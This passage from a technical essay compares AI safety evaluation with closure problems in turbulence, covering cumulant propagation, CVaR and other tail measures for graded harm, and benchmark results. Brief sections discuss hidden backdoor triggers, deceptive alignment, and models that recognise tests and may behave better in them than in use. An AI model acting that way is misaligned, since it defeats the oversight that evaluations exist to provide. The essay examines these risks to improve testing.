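where φ is the density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(z) is the probability that such a variable is below z. The program finds the variances and covariances under the same assumption and passes them to the next layer. This is a moment closure in the literal sense, since it replaces unknown averages with a function of known ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general pattern as alternating between "deduction" steps, which are exact, and "projection" steps, which simplify the result before the next calculation.

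More accurate versions also keep higher cumulants, which are combinations of moments that measure departures from a normal distribution. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance or covariance, while the third and all higher ones are zero for a normal distribution. The quasi-normal closure that produced negative energies in turbulence also neglected a cumulant by setting the fourth to zero. In a wide network with random weights, the neglected cumulants are likely to be small because each ReLU receives a weighted sum of hundreds of numbers, and such sums tend to be close to normally distributed.

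Theory and experiments support this. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width (the number of units per layer) and K is the highest order of cumulant that the program keeps. When Wu and colleagues removed features of the program that their analysis had identified as essential, the error no longer fell with width. In the simplest case, the reduced program followed only the means and assumed that every variance was 1. In narrow networks, keeping more cumulants could make the estimate worse, much as keeping more moments does not guarantee a better turbulence model.

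For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions beat direct sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget. In some cases they matched its error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they still often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimised them for the hardware.

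The advantage was greatest for rare events. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output is a probability. Direct sampling with N samples has a typical relative error of

√[(1 − p)/(pN)]

which reaches 100 percent when p is about 1/N. Below that, guessing zero is more accurate. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation had an error below 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about one in 570,000. It continued to beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

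Depth is a serious weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows as the Kth power of the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, going from 4 to 32 layers would multiply the error by 512, while the error of direct sampling does not grow with depth. ARC has said that its methods "break down as the depth grows", and in 2026 it opened a public contest to improve them. The contest runs on the platform AIcrowd, whose *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced an increase from 8 layers to 32 at the same width of 256. Sampling methods scored best at that depth in Phase 1. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the methods participants tried, lists moment and cumulant closures as "closed as a competitor".

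The networks in these experiments were also untrained, with random weights. Training can create specific higher-order patterns that matter a great deal, and ARC's algorithm would have to track them. ARC suspects that the algorithm could use additional information, updated throughout training, to determine which patterns to track, but it has not yet shown this. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the prompts people send to a chatbot.

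ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of why this research might still be worthwhile. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster then has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, which can be estimated by sampling each condition separately, using about 3 million samples in total instead of 10¹⁸. This estimate is only valid if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

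### Assumptions about the unseen tail

| Method | What the tester needs | What must be true of the part not sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Clean, independent outputs | Prompts in use come from the same distribution as in the test |
| Extreme-value forecast | A value of p for each tested prompt | The line through the ten highest scores continues |
| Importance sampling | The model's weights and a judge | The proposal produces every important kind of harmful output often enough |
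| Cumulant propagation | The weights and a formula for the inputs | The cumulants that the program drops are small |

The rule of three gives such a high limit because it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. The other three methods can reach much lower probabilities because they assume more. Of those three, only importance sampling does not extrapolate or assume a shape, but it estimates p only for the prompts that the tester gives it.

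A hidden trigger is a hard case for all of these methods. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase and never otherwise, and one prompt in a million contains the phrase. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss it 99.9 percent of the time. Every tested prompt would then have a failure probability p of zero, leaving no tail to extend, and importance sampling would correctly give zero for each one.

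The trigger would still be in the weights, and cases like this are part of why ARC wants to calculate from them. ARC hopes eventually to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while having other aims, even if the model's behaviour looks harmless on every training input. The current version of cumulant propagation could easily miss such a trigger, because it drops specific, higher-order patterns such as a response to one rare phrase.

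## Severity and measures of the tail

A judge that only passes or fails outputs gives the same score to a rude reply and a break-in at a real company. If one model is rude in 1 percent of its outputs and another breaks into real systems in 1 percent, both have a mean failure rate of 1 percent. No later analysis of the scores can distinguish the two models, because the judge discarded the difference before the scores were averaged. To preserve that difference, the judge has to grade how severe each failure is.

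### Grading harm

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a harm scale from 1 to 7. Grade 1 means essentially no negative consequences, grade 2 covers small losses and brief inconvenience, and grade 7 covers death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin. Adding these grades directly would count one death the same as seven outputs with essentially no negative consequences.

Testers can instead give each grade a weight and average the weights. Like the exponent in the toxic load formula, the weights make intense harm count for more. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a test of whether AI models write secure code, gives medium, high and critical cases weights of 1, 2 and 4. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, benchmark AI advice to doctors and give mild, moderate and severe medical harms weights of 1, 8 and 24 in the main score.

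A severity-weighted mean only partly solves the problem, because enough mild failures still add up to a severe one and the weights may have little to do with actual harm. Wu and colleagues chose their weights by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. Stability is useful for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe error does as much damage as 24 mild ones. They also report severe harm separately. Advice from the 24 AI systems in their main analysis had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test.

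The same mistake can also have very different consequences. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen for life. Leaving an old prescription out of a summary is usually harmless, but leaving out one for bleomycin could be fatal if the patient is about to have a general anaesthetic.

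Even a well-chosen weighted mean combines how often a model fails and how badly it fails into one number. *FUSE* (2026), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, therefore reports the two separately, along with their product, the expected harm. A model that complies with half of harmful requests at a severity of 20 out of 100 has an expected harm of 10, the same as a model that complies with a tenth of them at a severity of 100.

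### Quantile, CVaR and worst case

Suppose a tester grades 20 outputs from each of two models, D and E, using the NOHARM weights. Model D produces 17 harmless outputs, two moderate harms and one severe harm. Model E produces 15 harmless outputs and five moderate harms.

| Measure | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 15% | 25% |
| Mean harm | 2 | 2 |
| 90 percent quantile | 8 | 8 |
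| CVaR, worst 10 percent | 16 | 8 |
| Worst observed case | 24 | 8 |

The 90 percent quantile is the smallest value that at least 90 percent of the outputs do not exceed. With 20 outputs ordered from least to most harmful, it is the 18th, which is a moderate harm for both models. A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outputs beyond it are, so D's would still be 8 if its severe harm were a thousand times worse.

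Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst stated fraction of outputs. The worst 10 percent here is two outputs, so CVaR is (8 + 24)/2 = 16 for D and (8 + 8)/2 = 8 for E. In general, for a worst fraction q,

CVaR = (1/q) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − q to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the quantile at level u. The worst observed case is simply the largest harm in the sample. It depends on a single output, and it tends to rise as the sample grows even if the model stays the same.

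Quantiles can also be misleading when risks combine. Suppose a company runs two AI agents, each of which causes a harm of 100 on 3 percent of days, never on the same day. The 95 percent quantile of daily harm is 0 for each agent but 100 for the two together, because harm occurs on 6 percent of days. If the company sets a limit on this quantile and checks each agent separately, it could approve both and still exceed the limit. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, use a similar example from finance and prove that the CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. In the example here, the CVaR for the worst 5 percent of days is 60 for each agent and 100 for the two together.

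### CVaR on pass-or-fail scores

If every output scores either 0 or 1, CVaR contains nothing that the failure rate does not. Let f be the failure rate. When f is smaller than q, the worst fraction q consists of all the failures and some successes, so its average is f/q. When f is at least q, the worst fraction contains only failures and its average is 1. Therefore

CVaR = f/q, capped at 1

Models A, B and C all fail on 1 percent of outputs, so each has a CVaR of 20 percent for the worst 5 percent of outputs. Because this measure is capped at 100 percent, a model that fails on 6 percent of outputs gets the same score as one that fails on 60 percent.

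Some papers define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or above the quantile, which gives the wrong value on such data. With a failure rate of 1 percent, the 95 percent quantile is 0. Every output scores at least 0, so the formula returns the mean of all outputs. Acerbi and Tasche recommend the definition based on quantiles because it also works for discrete outcomes.

CVaR becomes informative when the quantity it averages has more than two possible values, such as graded severity or the per-prompt failure probability p. Over the worst 5 percent of prompts, the average p is 1 percent for A, about 12 percent for C and 20 percent for B.

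### SHARP and the worst 5 percent of prompts

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied CVaR to graded harm. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and collected one answer per prompt. Three AI judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined the judges' scores in a way that gives extra influence to the most severe judge, which produced four numbers h between 0 and 1. The total risk of an answer is

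L = sum over the four kinds of harm of −ln(1 − h)

The logarithm makes scores near 1 count heavily. Four scores of 0.1 give a total of 0.42, while a single score of 0.9 gives 2.30. The table shows six of the 11 models:

| Model | Mean risk | CVaR, worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 |
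| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

The paper's abstract reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but its CVaR figures don't show this. Among models whose means differ by less than 10 percent, the largest difference in CVaR is about 13 percent. The mean and CVaR rank all 11 models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and the 95 percent CVaR intervals for those two overlap widely (3.30 to 4.25 and 3.15 to 3.83). The paper presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as an example of CVaR changing a decision, but both measures rank them seventh and eighth.

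So SHARP is better evidence that a tail measure is practical than that it changes which model looks safest. Its breakdown of the tail may be more useful, because a developer could use it to decide what to fix. Bias accounted for 44 percent of the risk in the worst answers from Llama 3.3 70B, while unreliable information was the largest part for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33 percent. But with only one answer per prompt, we can't tell whether a terrible score came from the prompt or from random variation in the model's answers.

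### Limiting the tail during training

Developers can also try to control the tail during training. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken a model's safety. Many methods counter this by limiting the average damage on a set of safety examples. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that such a limit can permit frequent violations. It measures the damage d to an example as the fall in the log probability of a safe reply. Even if the average d stays below 0.02, almost 20 percent of the examples could have a d above 0.1, provided the rest did not get worse.

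They therefore set a chance constraint, under which at most 5 percent of examples may have a d above 0.1. This is the same as keeping the 95 percent quantile of d at or below 0.1. Training needs a quantity that changes gradually, however, and a count of violations jumps. So they replace each violation with

max(1 + 10(d − 0.1), 0)

and require its average to be at most 0.05. With these settings, which they use in their main experiments, the expression simplifies to max(10d, 0). The method therefore limits the average damage after all, with improvements counted as zero, but to a very strict 0.005. Any set of examples that meets this limit also satisfies the chance constraint, and its CVaR over the worst 5 percent can't exceed 0.1. A strict enough limit on the mean of a quantity that is never negative also limits its tail.

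To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three small open models on 5,000 safe replies. They then fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up half of the data in the main experiments. Each model answered 700 new harmful prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful, flagging any above 0.4. The table gives the results for Qwen 3.5 4B, with fine-tuning on a task that involves judging the sentiment of text:

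| Version | Flagged | Median | 90 percent quantile | 99 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 0.365 | 0.707 | 0.938 |
| After safety training | 35.0% | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.961 |
| Then ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.446 | 0.890 | 0.992 |
| Or constrained fine-tuning | 34.0% | 0.272 | 0.726 | 0.947 |

Safety training reduced the share of flagged answers and the median but slightly raised the upper quantiles. A rise this small from one training run could be noise, but the flagged share alone would not have shown it. The worst observed value was between 0.98 and 1 for every version, so it is almost useless for comparing them.

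The constrained method kept the model about as safe as it had been before fine-tuning, but the model reached only 27 percent accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 63 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The method also did not always produce the best tail. For Qwen 3.5 9B on the sentiment task, its 90 percent quantile was 0.836, worse than the 0.771 achieved by a competing method.

These quantiles measure the classifier's confidence that an answer is harmful, not how severe the harm would be, so an answer that is certainly rude could score higher than one that might be lethal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the upper quantiles were so close to 1 under every method that the researchers reported the median in the main results instead.

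### Noise, judges and prompts

A tail measure uses only a small part of the data, which makes it noisier than the mean. The worst 5 percent of SHARP's prompts is about 45 prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95 percent interval runs from 2.00 to 2.31 for the mean but from 6.89 to 10.17 for CVaR. Estimates get noisier further into the tail. In one set of simulations in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (2016), estimates from 1,000 observations had a standard deviation of 0.063 for the 95 percent quantile and 0.497 for the 99.9 percent quantile. Quadrupling the data roughly halved both standard deviations.

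Noise can also make a tail appear where none exists. Model A has a true p of 1 percent on every prompt. If a tester takes ten outputs per prompt, about 10 percent of the prompts will show at least one failure by chance, and the worst 5 percent will have an average observed failure rate of about 11 percent.

Still, a noisy measure can separate models whose scores are far apart. Abhishek and colleagues could distinguish 44 of their 55 pairs of models by CVaR, and they recommend sorting models into tiers rather than ranking them exactly. More efficient sampling also helps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that, like Parulekar and Liu's, moves in stages towards prompts that trigger more severe behaviour.

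Judges' errors are harder to deal with, because false alarms with high scores land in the tail. If a judge wrongly gives 1 percent of harmless outputs the maximum score of 1, the mean rises by about 0.01, but CVaR for the worst 5 percent can rise by 0.2. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that one widely used judge made such errors, giving an average of 0.961 out of 1 to replies that agreed to a harmful request but contained nothing useful. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores with the verdicts of two experts on 100 counselling dialogues. Cohen's kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39, even though the experts only had to decide whether each dialogue was harmful.

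One remedy is to have people grade severity in advance. For NOHARM, three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible medical actions, and the AI judge only had to match a model's advice to that list. The judge agreed with doctors on the matches as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8. Because ratings of severe harm are "inherently noisy", Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three doctors had rated it severe. Another remedy is to correct the judge statistically. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a sample of human scores to keep the quantile or CVaR of the human scores below a limit when a biased machine does the routine scoring. However, its toxicity experiments used a second machine in place of the humans.

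The tail also depends on which prompts are in the test. In SHARP, differences between prompts explained 25.8 percent of the variance in risk, and differences between models explained 13.9 percent. If a tester doubled the number of prompts by adding harmless ones, the worst 5 percent of the new test would be the worst 10 percent of the old one, and CVaR would usually fall. The mean has a similar weakness, and no choice of statistic removes it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* reports that its estimated probabilities of severe behaviour varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

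### Cut-offs and expected harm

CVaR also requires a choice of cut-off, which data alone cannot determine. D's CVaR is 24 for the worst 5 percent of outputs, 16 for the worst 10 percent and 8 for the worst 25 percent, where it equals E's. The choice may matter less in practice. In SHARP, changing the cut-off from 5 percent to 10 or 2.5 percent altered the order of only one pair of models in each case. Using the mean is also a choice of cut-off, since the mean is the CVaR for the worst 100 percent.

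A deeper objection is that expected harm may already be the right basis for decisions. If the weights are correct, a severe harm is by definition as bad as three moderate ones, and D and E are equally bad. Anyone who still prefers E seems to believe that the weight for severe harm is too low. They could raise it and keep using the mean. For example, if a severe harm counted as four moderate ones, E would have the lower mean.

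This argument is stronger at scale. Over a million independent outputs, D and E would each cause a total harm of about 2 million. In the worst 5 percent of such deployments, the average total would be only about 0.6 percent higher than this for D and 0.4 percent higher for E. A large tail for single outputs is therefore a poor guide to the tail of the total, as long as the outputs are independent.

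The argument is weaker when failures share a cause, because the bad outcomes then occur together. It also relies on the assumption that good outcomes for some people can offset harm to others, but a patient who receives the severe error gains nothing from the safe advice given to others. Finally, it requires correct weights, which nobody has for harms as different as an insult and a death. A tester who uses only a few grades can leave the weighting to readers by publishing the share of outputs at each grade. For D, the shares are 85 percent harmless, 10 percent moderate and 5 percent severe, and anyone can use them to calculate the mean, a quantile or CVaR with their own weights.

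## Where the comparison with turbulence fails

A tester can publish the share of outputs at each grade of harm, but an engineer who has computed only a mean flow can't publish the strength of its gusts, because the calculation never contained them. Differences like this could make turbulence a poor guide to AI evaluation. The comparison depends on six premises:

1. Averaging outputs produces the same kind of thing as averaging a flow.
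2. People use an average score to predict later averages, as they do with a mean flow.
3. It doesn't matter that a fluid is continuous and a model's outputs are discrete.
4. Known laws restrict what the missing averages can be.
5. Averaging removes detail for good.
6. The system behaves the same way when people test it or look for its failures.

Several of these are false for AI evaluation, but that matters only if a closure problem requires them.

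### The general definition of a closure problem

According to Sanderse, Stinis and colleagues, in *Scientific Machine Learning for Closure Models in Multiscale Problems*, a closure problem arises when a model of some quantities depends on others that are of no interest in themselves but have too large an effect to ignore. Let u be the full state of a system and F the rule that it follows. The missing term is then

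⟨F(u)⟩ − F(⟨u⟩)

The commutator error is the difference between applying a rule and then averaging, and averaging first and then applying the rule. When the rule is to square a number, the error is the variance. For a flow, it consists of the Reynolds stress terms in the averaged equations. A closure model estimates the error from the average ⟨u⟩ alone.

Kuehn (2015), in *Moment Closure*, gives a broader version. The modeller chooses any set of summary quantities that the full state determines, and derives an equation for how each one changes. If those equations contain quantities outside the chosen set, the modeller needs a formula for them, called the closure. Kuehn notes that there are relatively few rigorous proofs that such formulas work. *On the stupendous beauty of closure* (2009) describes the goal as an autonomous set of equations, one that contains only the quantities it predicts.

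### Two replies have no average

The average of 2 and 8 metres per second is 5 metres per second, which is also a velocity. An engineer can put a mean velocity back into the equations of motion and see which terms are missing. But a refusal and a set of instructions for making a weapon have no average reply. Testers could convert each reply into a list of numbers and average the lists, but the result might not correspond to any text. They therefore average the judge's scores, but a model can't continue a conversation from a score of 0.01. If u is the text itself, ⟨u⟩ doesn't exist, so the commutator error doesn't either.

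However, Kuehn's version needs only summary quantities, which don't have to be possible states of the system. For example, the average number of molecules in a box can be 9.6, which no actual box can contain, and chemists still have closure problems with such averages. The first premise is therefore false, but a closure problem doesn't require it.

Two engineers who measure the same flow correctly will agree on its mean velocity. Texts have no average, so testers average a judge's scores instead, and testers who use different judges may be averaging different quantities.

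### Most scores do not feed into a calculation

A program that solves the averaged flow equations uses the mean flow at one moment to calculate the mean flow at the next, so it needs the Reynolds stresses at every step. A reported failure rate usually isn't used to calculate anything further. The closure problem arises when somebody tries to calculate an average instead of measuring it, so such a failure rate doesn't have one, and neither does a measured wind speed, however turbulent the wind is.

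Even then, the calculation may be harmless, because the mean rate is the only average needed to calculate the expected number of failures. This is the main reason the comparison with turbulence doesn't apply to most published scores.

Some uses of an average score do resemble the mean flow. In forecasting the effect of training, for example, the average before training doesn't determine the average after it. Suppose two models each fail on 1 percent of outputs on average. Model A fails 1 percent of the time on every prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never fails on the rest. If an update halves the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), on every prompt, Model A's failure rate falls to about 0.5 percent. Model B's stays at 1 percent, because half of infinite odds is still infinite.

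With many small updates, this becomes a chain of equations. If each update lowers the odds by a small fraction c, p falls by about c × p(1 − p), so the moments change by

change in ⟨p⟩ = −c(⟨p⟩ − ⟨p²⟩)

change in ⟨p²⟩ = −2c(⟨p²⟩ − ⟨p³⟩)

and so on. Each equation contains the next moment, as in the equation dx/dt = −x². Real training changes some prompts more than others, so this is only an illustration. A developer can also avoid the calculation by testing the updated model.

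Averaging can also make a system's history matter. Girimaji points out that the complete state of a flow determines its future without any record of the past, but the averaged state does not. Two flows with the same mean now can develop differently because the fluctuations that the average leaves out have different histories. Likewise, two groups of agents with the same share of correct runs at step five may have different prospects if they made their mistakes at different times.

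### Closure problems with discrete counts

Closure belongs to the mathematics of continuous fields, while a language model picks separate tokens and a judge marks each output as a pass or a fail. This difference does not by itself rule out the comparison, because a fluid is also made of separate particles. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) derives the equations of fluid motion from Newton's laws for a large number of colliding spheres, completing a programme that David Hilbert proposed in 1900.

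The derivation first lets the number of spheres grow while the spheres shrink, so that the collision rate stays fixed. In this limit, the joint probability for several spheres approaches the product of their separate probabilities, so closure by independence is a theorem here instead of an assumption. The derivation then lets the collision rate grow without limit to obtain the fluid equations. The result covers a dilute gas in a periodic box, not a liquid, but it shows that a continuous velocity field can itself be an average over discrete particles.

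Closure problems also occur when the quantity being averaged is a whole number. Suppose that molecules in a well-mixed box destroy each other in pairs, and that each pair reacts at a rate μ. A box with N molecules has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and every reaction removes two molecules, so the mean number falls according to

d⟨N⟩/dt = −μ⟨N(N − 1)⟩

If every box in a collection contains four molecules, the right side is −12μ. If half of the boxes contain two and the other half six, the mean is still four but the right side is −16μ. So the mean alone doesn't determine its own rate of change, even though every N is a whole number.

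Krstulovic, Cencini and Bec (2012), in *Effective rates in dilute reaction-advection systems*, give the whole chain. Let F₁ be the mean of N, F₂ the mean of N(N − 1), F₃ the mean of N(N − 1)(N − 2), and so on. Then

dFₙ/dt = −(μ/2) n(n − 1) Fₙ − μn Fₙ₊₁

Because molecules are discrete, their chain can end, unlike the chain for a turbulent flow. If no box starts with more than four molecules, F₅ is zero and the chain stops there. The chain for repeated attempts at a prompt also ends, since the probability of a failure within N attempts depends on only N moments, but even a finite chain can be too long to be useful.

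The usual closure for the molecules replaces ⟨N(N − 1)⟩ with ⟨N⟩², which is reasonable when N is large. For boxes that start with four molecules, it gives a mean of 4/(1 + 4μt), while the exact mean is

2.4e^(−μt) + 1.6e^(−6μt)

When μt is 1, the closure gives 0.80 and the exact answer is 0.89. When μt is 5, the closure gives 0.19 and the exact answer is 0.016, so the closure is about 12 times too high. It fails because in the closure fractions of a molecule keep reacting, but in reality most boxes are empty and the rest contain a single pair.

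Erban, Chapman and Maini (2007), in *A practical guide to stochastic simulations of reaction-diffusion processes*, found a similar error in a system that keeps running. Molecules of type A destroy each other in pairs and destroy molecules of type B, while new molecules of both types appear at constant rates. The equations that ignore fluctuations predict 10 molecules of each type in the long run, but simulations of individual reactions gave averages of 9.6 for A and 12.2 for B.

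The closure problem comes from interaction. *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics* (Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima, 2016) shows that the equations for the moments are closed if every reaction involves at most one molecule, and that reactions between two molecules create an infinite chain of equations, as products of velocities do in a flow. Some chemists calculate upper and lower limits on the moments instead of guessing the missing ones, as in *Dynamic Bounds on Stochastic Chemical Kinetic Systems Using Semidefinite Programming* (2018). Singh and Singh's range of possible success rates in AI testing serves the same purpose.

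Even values that can only be 0 or 1, like a judge's verdicts, can have a closure problem. Kuehn gives the example of an infection spreading through a network of people who are each either infected or healthy. New infections occur along links between an infected and a healthy person. Suppose four people stand in a ring and two of them are infected. If the infected people are neighbours, there are two such links. If they stand opposite each other, there are four, so the infection initially spreads twice as fast, even though the average number of infected people is two in both cases.

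The discreteness of pass-or-fail scores is not the decisive difference from turbulence. The average of a single pass-or-fail score determines all its higher moments, but averages alone don't determine the average product of two different people's values, of two scores for the same prompt, or of scores for two steps of the same run.

It can still matter for rare events. Elgart and Kamenev, in *Rare Events Statistics in Reaction–Diffusion Systems*, replaced the number of molecules in the pair reaction with a continuous quantity that drifts and diffuses. This gave accurate probabilities for ordinary fluctuations but significantly wrong ones for rare events. When 20 molecules remain on average, the chance that the box is already empty is roughly 2 in 100 billion by their more exact method. A bell curve fitted to the ordinary fluctuations would overstate that chance more than a thousandfold.

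### Failure probabilities are continuous but not smooth

A single output either fails or doesn't, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* relies on the fact that p, the probability of failure for a given prompt, can take any value from 0 to 1. In this respect, p resembles a velocity or a concentration. However, viscosity smooths a flow, so the velocity hardly changes between two points that are close enough together, while nothing comparable is known to smooth p over prompts. Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary rewording can change p by several orders of magnitude.

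Averages over many prompts are steadier. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared attack success rates for requests translated into 44 languages and for paraphrases of those translations. Paraphrasing raised the average rate from 0.2 to 0.3 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and from 9.3 to 11.2 percent for Olmo-3.1-32B. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the paraphrases succeeded more often in 4,554 combinations of language and request, and the original translation did in 2,603, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average.

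An engineer might estimate the velocity between two sensors from their readings, but a tester can't estimate p for a new prompt from its value for a similar one. The mean over a large, representative set of prompts is more reliable than any estimate of which prompts produce failures.

### Physical laws restrict a turbulence closure

A turbulence closure has to obey conservation laws. The missing term in the averaged equations consists of derivatives of stresses, so it can only move momentum from one place to another. Even a poor closure of this form can't create momentum inside the fluid. The laws of motion also don't depend on which way the whole apparatus faces, which rules out many formulas. Sanderse and colleagues treat such laws and symmetries as an important guide for learned closures.

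Turbulence also has regularities that hold across many flows. Girimaji notes that small eddies have nearly universal statistics in most flows with a high Reynolds number. Energy mostly passes between eddies of similar size, so researchers can model the smallest eddies using information from the next larger ones. Two incompressible flows with the same shape and Reynolds number obey the same equations after rescaling, so engineers can learn about an aircraft from a small model in a wind tunnel.

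Three things could play a similar role in AI testing, but all are weaker. The first is the mathematics of probability. Because p lies between 0 and 1, the probability of at least one failure in N attempts can't fall as N grows, and the moments of p must be those of a possible distribution. These limits are useful, but they correspond to the rule that turbulent energy can't be negative. A closure can obey that rule and still be wrong, as Kraichnan's was.

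Another candidate is the regular pattern in the tail of p. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000, and 86 percent of its forecasts for dangerous requests were correct to within a factor of ten. But the pattern is a straight line that a tester must fit again for each model and set of prompts. The power laws that Schaeffer and colleagues found for repeated attacks also had different exponents for different models, so testers have no universal value to use instead.

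The third is the order in which prompts fail. After N attempts, prompts with p near 1/N matter most for the next few, just as eddies interact most with others of similar size. A tester who knows the results for 100 attempts can therefore predict the results for 200 better than those for 10,000. However, prompts don't pass anything to each other, and no law connects the number of prompts with p near one in a hundred to the number with p near one in a million.

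AI testers also have no equivalent of the Reynolds number. They can make a test resemble real use, as OpenAI did with real conversations, but there is no quantity they can match between the two to guarantee the same failure rate.

Turbulence's advantage over AI testing is smaller than it may seem, because its laws haven't produced a closure that works for every flow. Girimaji compares turbulence with a gas, where the random motion of molecules leads to a simple formula for viscosity. Deriving that formula requires colliding molecules to have uncorrelated velocities, a wide gap between molecular and visible scales, and a state close to equilibrium. Turbulence can violate all three conditions, since it has organised eddies and a continuous range of sizes, and is often far from equilibrium. So the fourth premise holds only partly for turbulence and hardly at all for AI testing. AI testing still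 has a closure problem, but the weakness of this premise makes a reliable closure model harder to justify.

### Testers can return to the transcripts

A calculation of the mean flow never produces the individual fluctuations, so nobody can examine them later, but a tester usually has every output before taking the average. If the organisation keeps the transcripts, it can apply a new judge, count a different kind of failure or calculate a higher moment years later. Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins by going back to saved transcripts.

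Researchers have used stored outputs to explain scores as well as to correct them. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) sorted 10,430 failures from 83,040 runs on altered versions of test problems. Answers that echoed the original problem made up 0.21 percent of all runs, which suggests that memorised answers were not the main cause of failure. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) found that 52 of 450 outputs from Qwen models on maths problems had no available answer, compared with 7 of 300 from DeepSeek models. A plain accuracy score counts such an output as a wrong answer.

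Turbulence researchers also have records, from laboratory measurements and full simulations, and they use them to build closures. But an engineer uses the averaged equations because a full simulation would take too much computation, whereas a tester already has the outputs and chooses to report their average.

Transcripts help only if somebody reads them, and a company with billions of conversations may be unable to keep or review them all. They also record only the outputs that the model produced during the test. If the test took one output per prompt, even a complete archive isn't enough to estimate the second moment of p. The tester would have to run the same prompts again, which is possible if the model is still available.

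### Users and models can adapt

Turbulence has no equivalent of the people who look for prompts that make a model fail. Once they share what works, the mix of prompts changes, and the old average score no longer describes the prompts the model receives.

A simple case shows that this can create a closure problem of its own. Suppose that in each round, users repeat prompts in proportion to how often those prompts produced a failure in the previous round. The mean failure rate in the second round is then

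⟨p²⟩ / ⟨p⟩

where the averages are over the original prompts. In the third round it is ⟨p³⟩/⟨p²⟩, and every further round needs another moment. All three of the models compared earlier start at 1 percent. In the second round, A stays at 1 percent, B jumps to 100 percent, and C, whose failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, reaches 10 percent. C then rises to 17.5 percent in the third round. Real attackers also invent new prompts, which no moment of the original distribution can predict.

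The model may also adapt to being tested. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests as tests. That doesn't prove that it behaved differently in them, but a model that did could fail less often in tests than in use. Water can also behave differently in a test channel than in a river, but only because the physical conditions differ, and an engineer can measure those. A model might respond to any detail that makes a prompt look artificial.

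When a model recognises that it is being tested, the test measures the wrong distribution, and knowing all of that distribution's moments wouldn't help. This is therefore not a closure problem. In this respect, AI evaluation is harder than turbulence modelling, and the comparison offers no remedy.

### When an evaluation has a closure problem

An evaluation has a closure problem in the strict sense only if four conditions hold.

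The comparison with turbulence applies only if the tester is trying to calculate one average from others. It fails when the tester scores complete runs of an agent, because this measures the success rate directly.

The calculation must also involve an operation that doesn't commute with averaging, such as raising p to a power or multiplying scores from different steps. The expected number of failures doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the chance of at least one failure when each output answers a new, independently drawn prompt.

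The comparison also requires that the tester's averages allow more than one answer. If they show that p has no variance, only one answer is possible.

Finally, a closure problem exists only if the tester cannot or will not measure what is missing. A tester with 100 outputs per prompt has a closure problem for 1,000 attempts but not for 50.

Forecasting the result of 1,000 attempts from 16 outputs per prompt normally meets all four conditions, but reporting how often a model failed in a test does not meet even the first.
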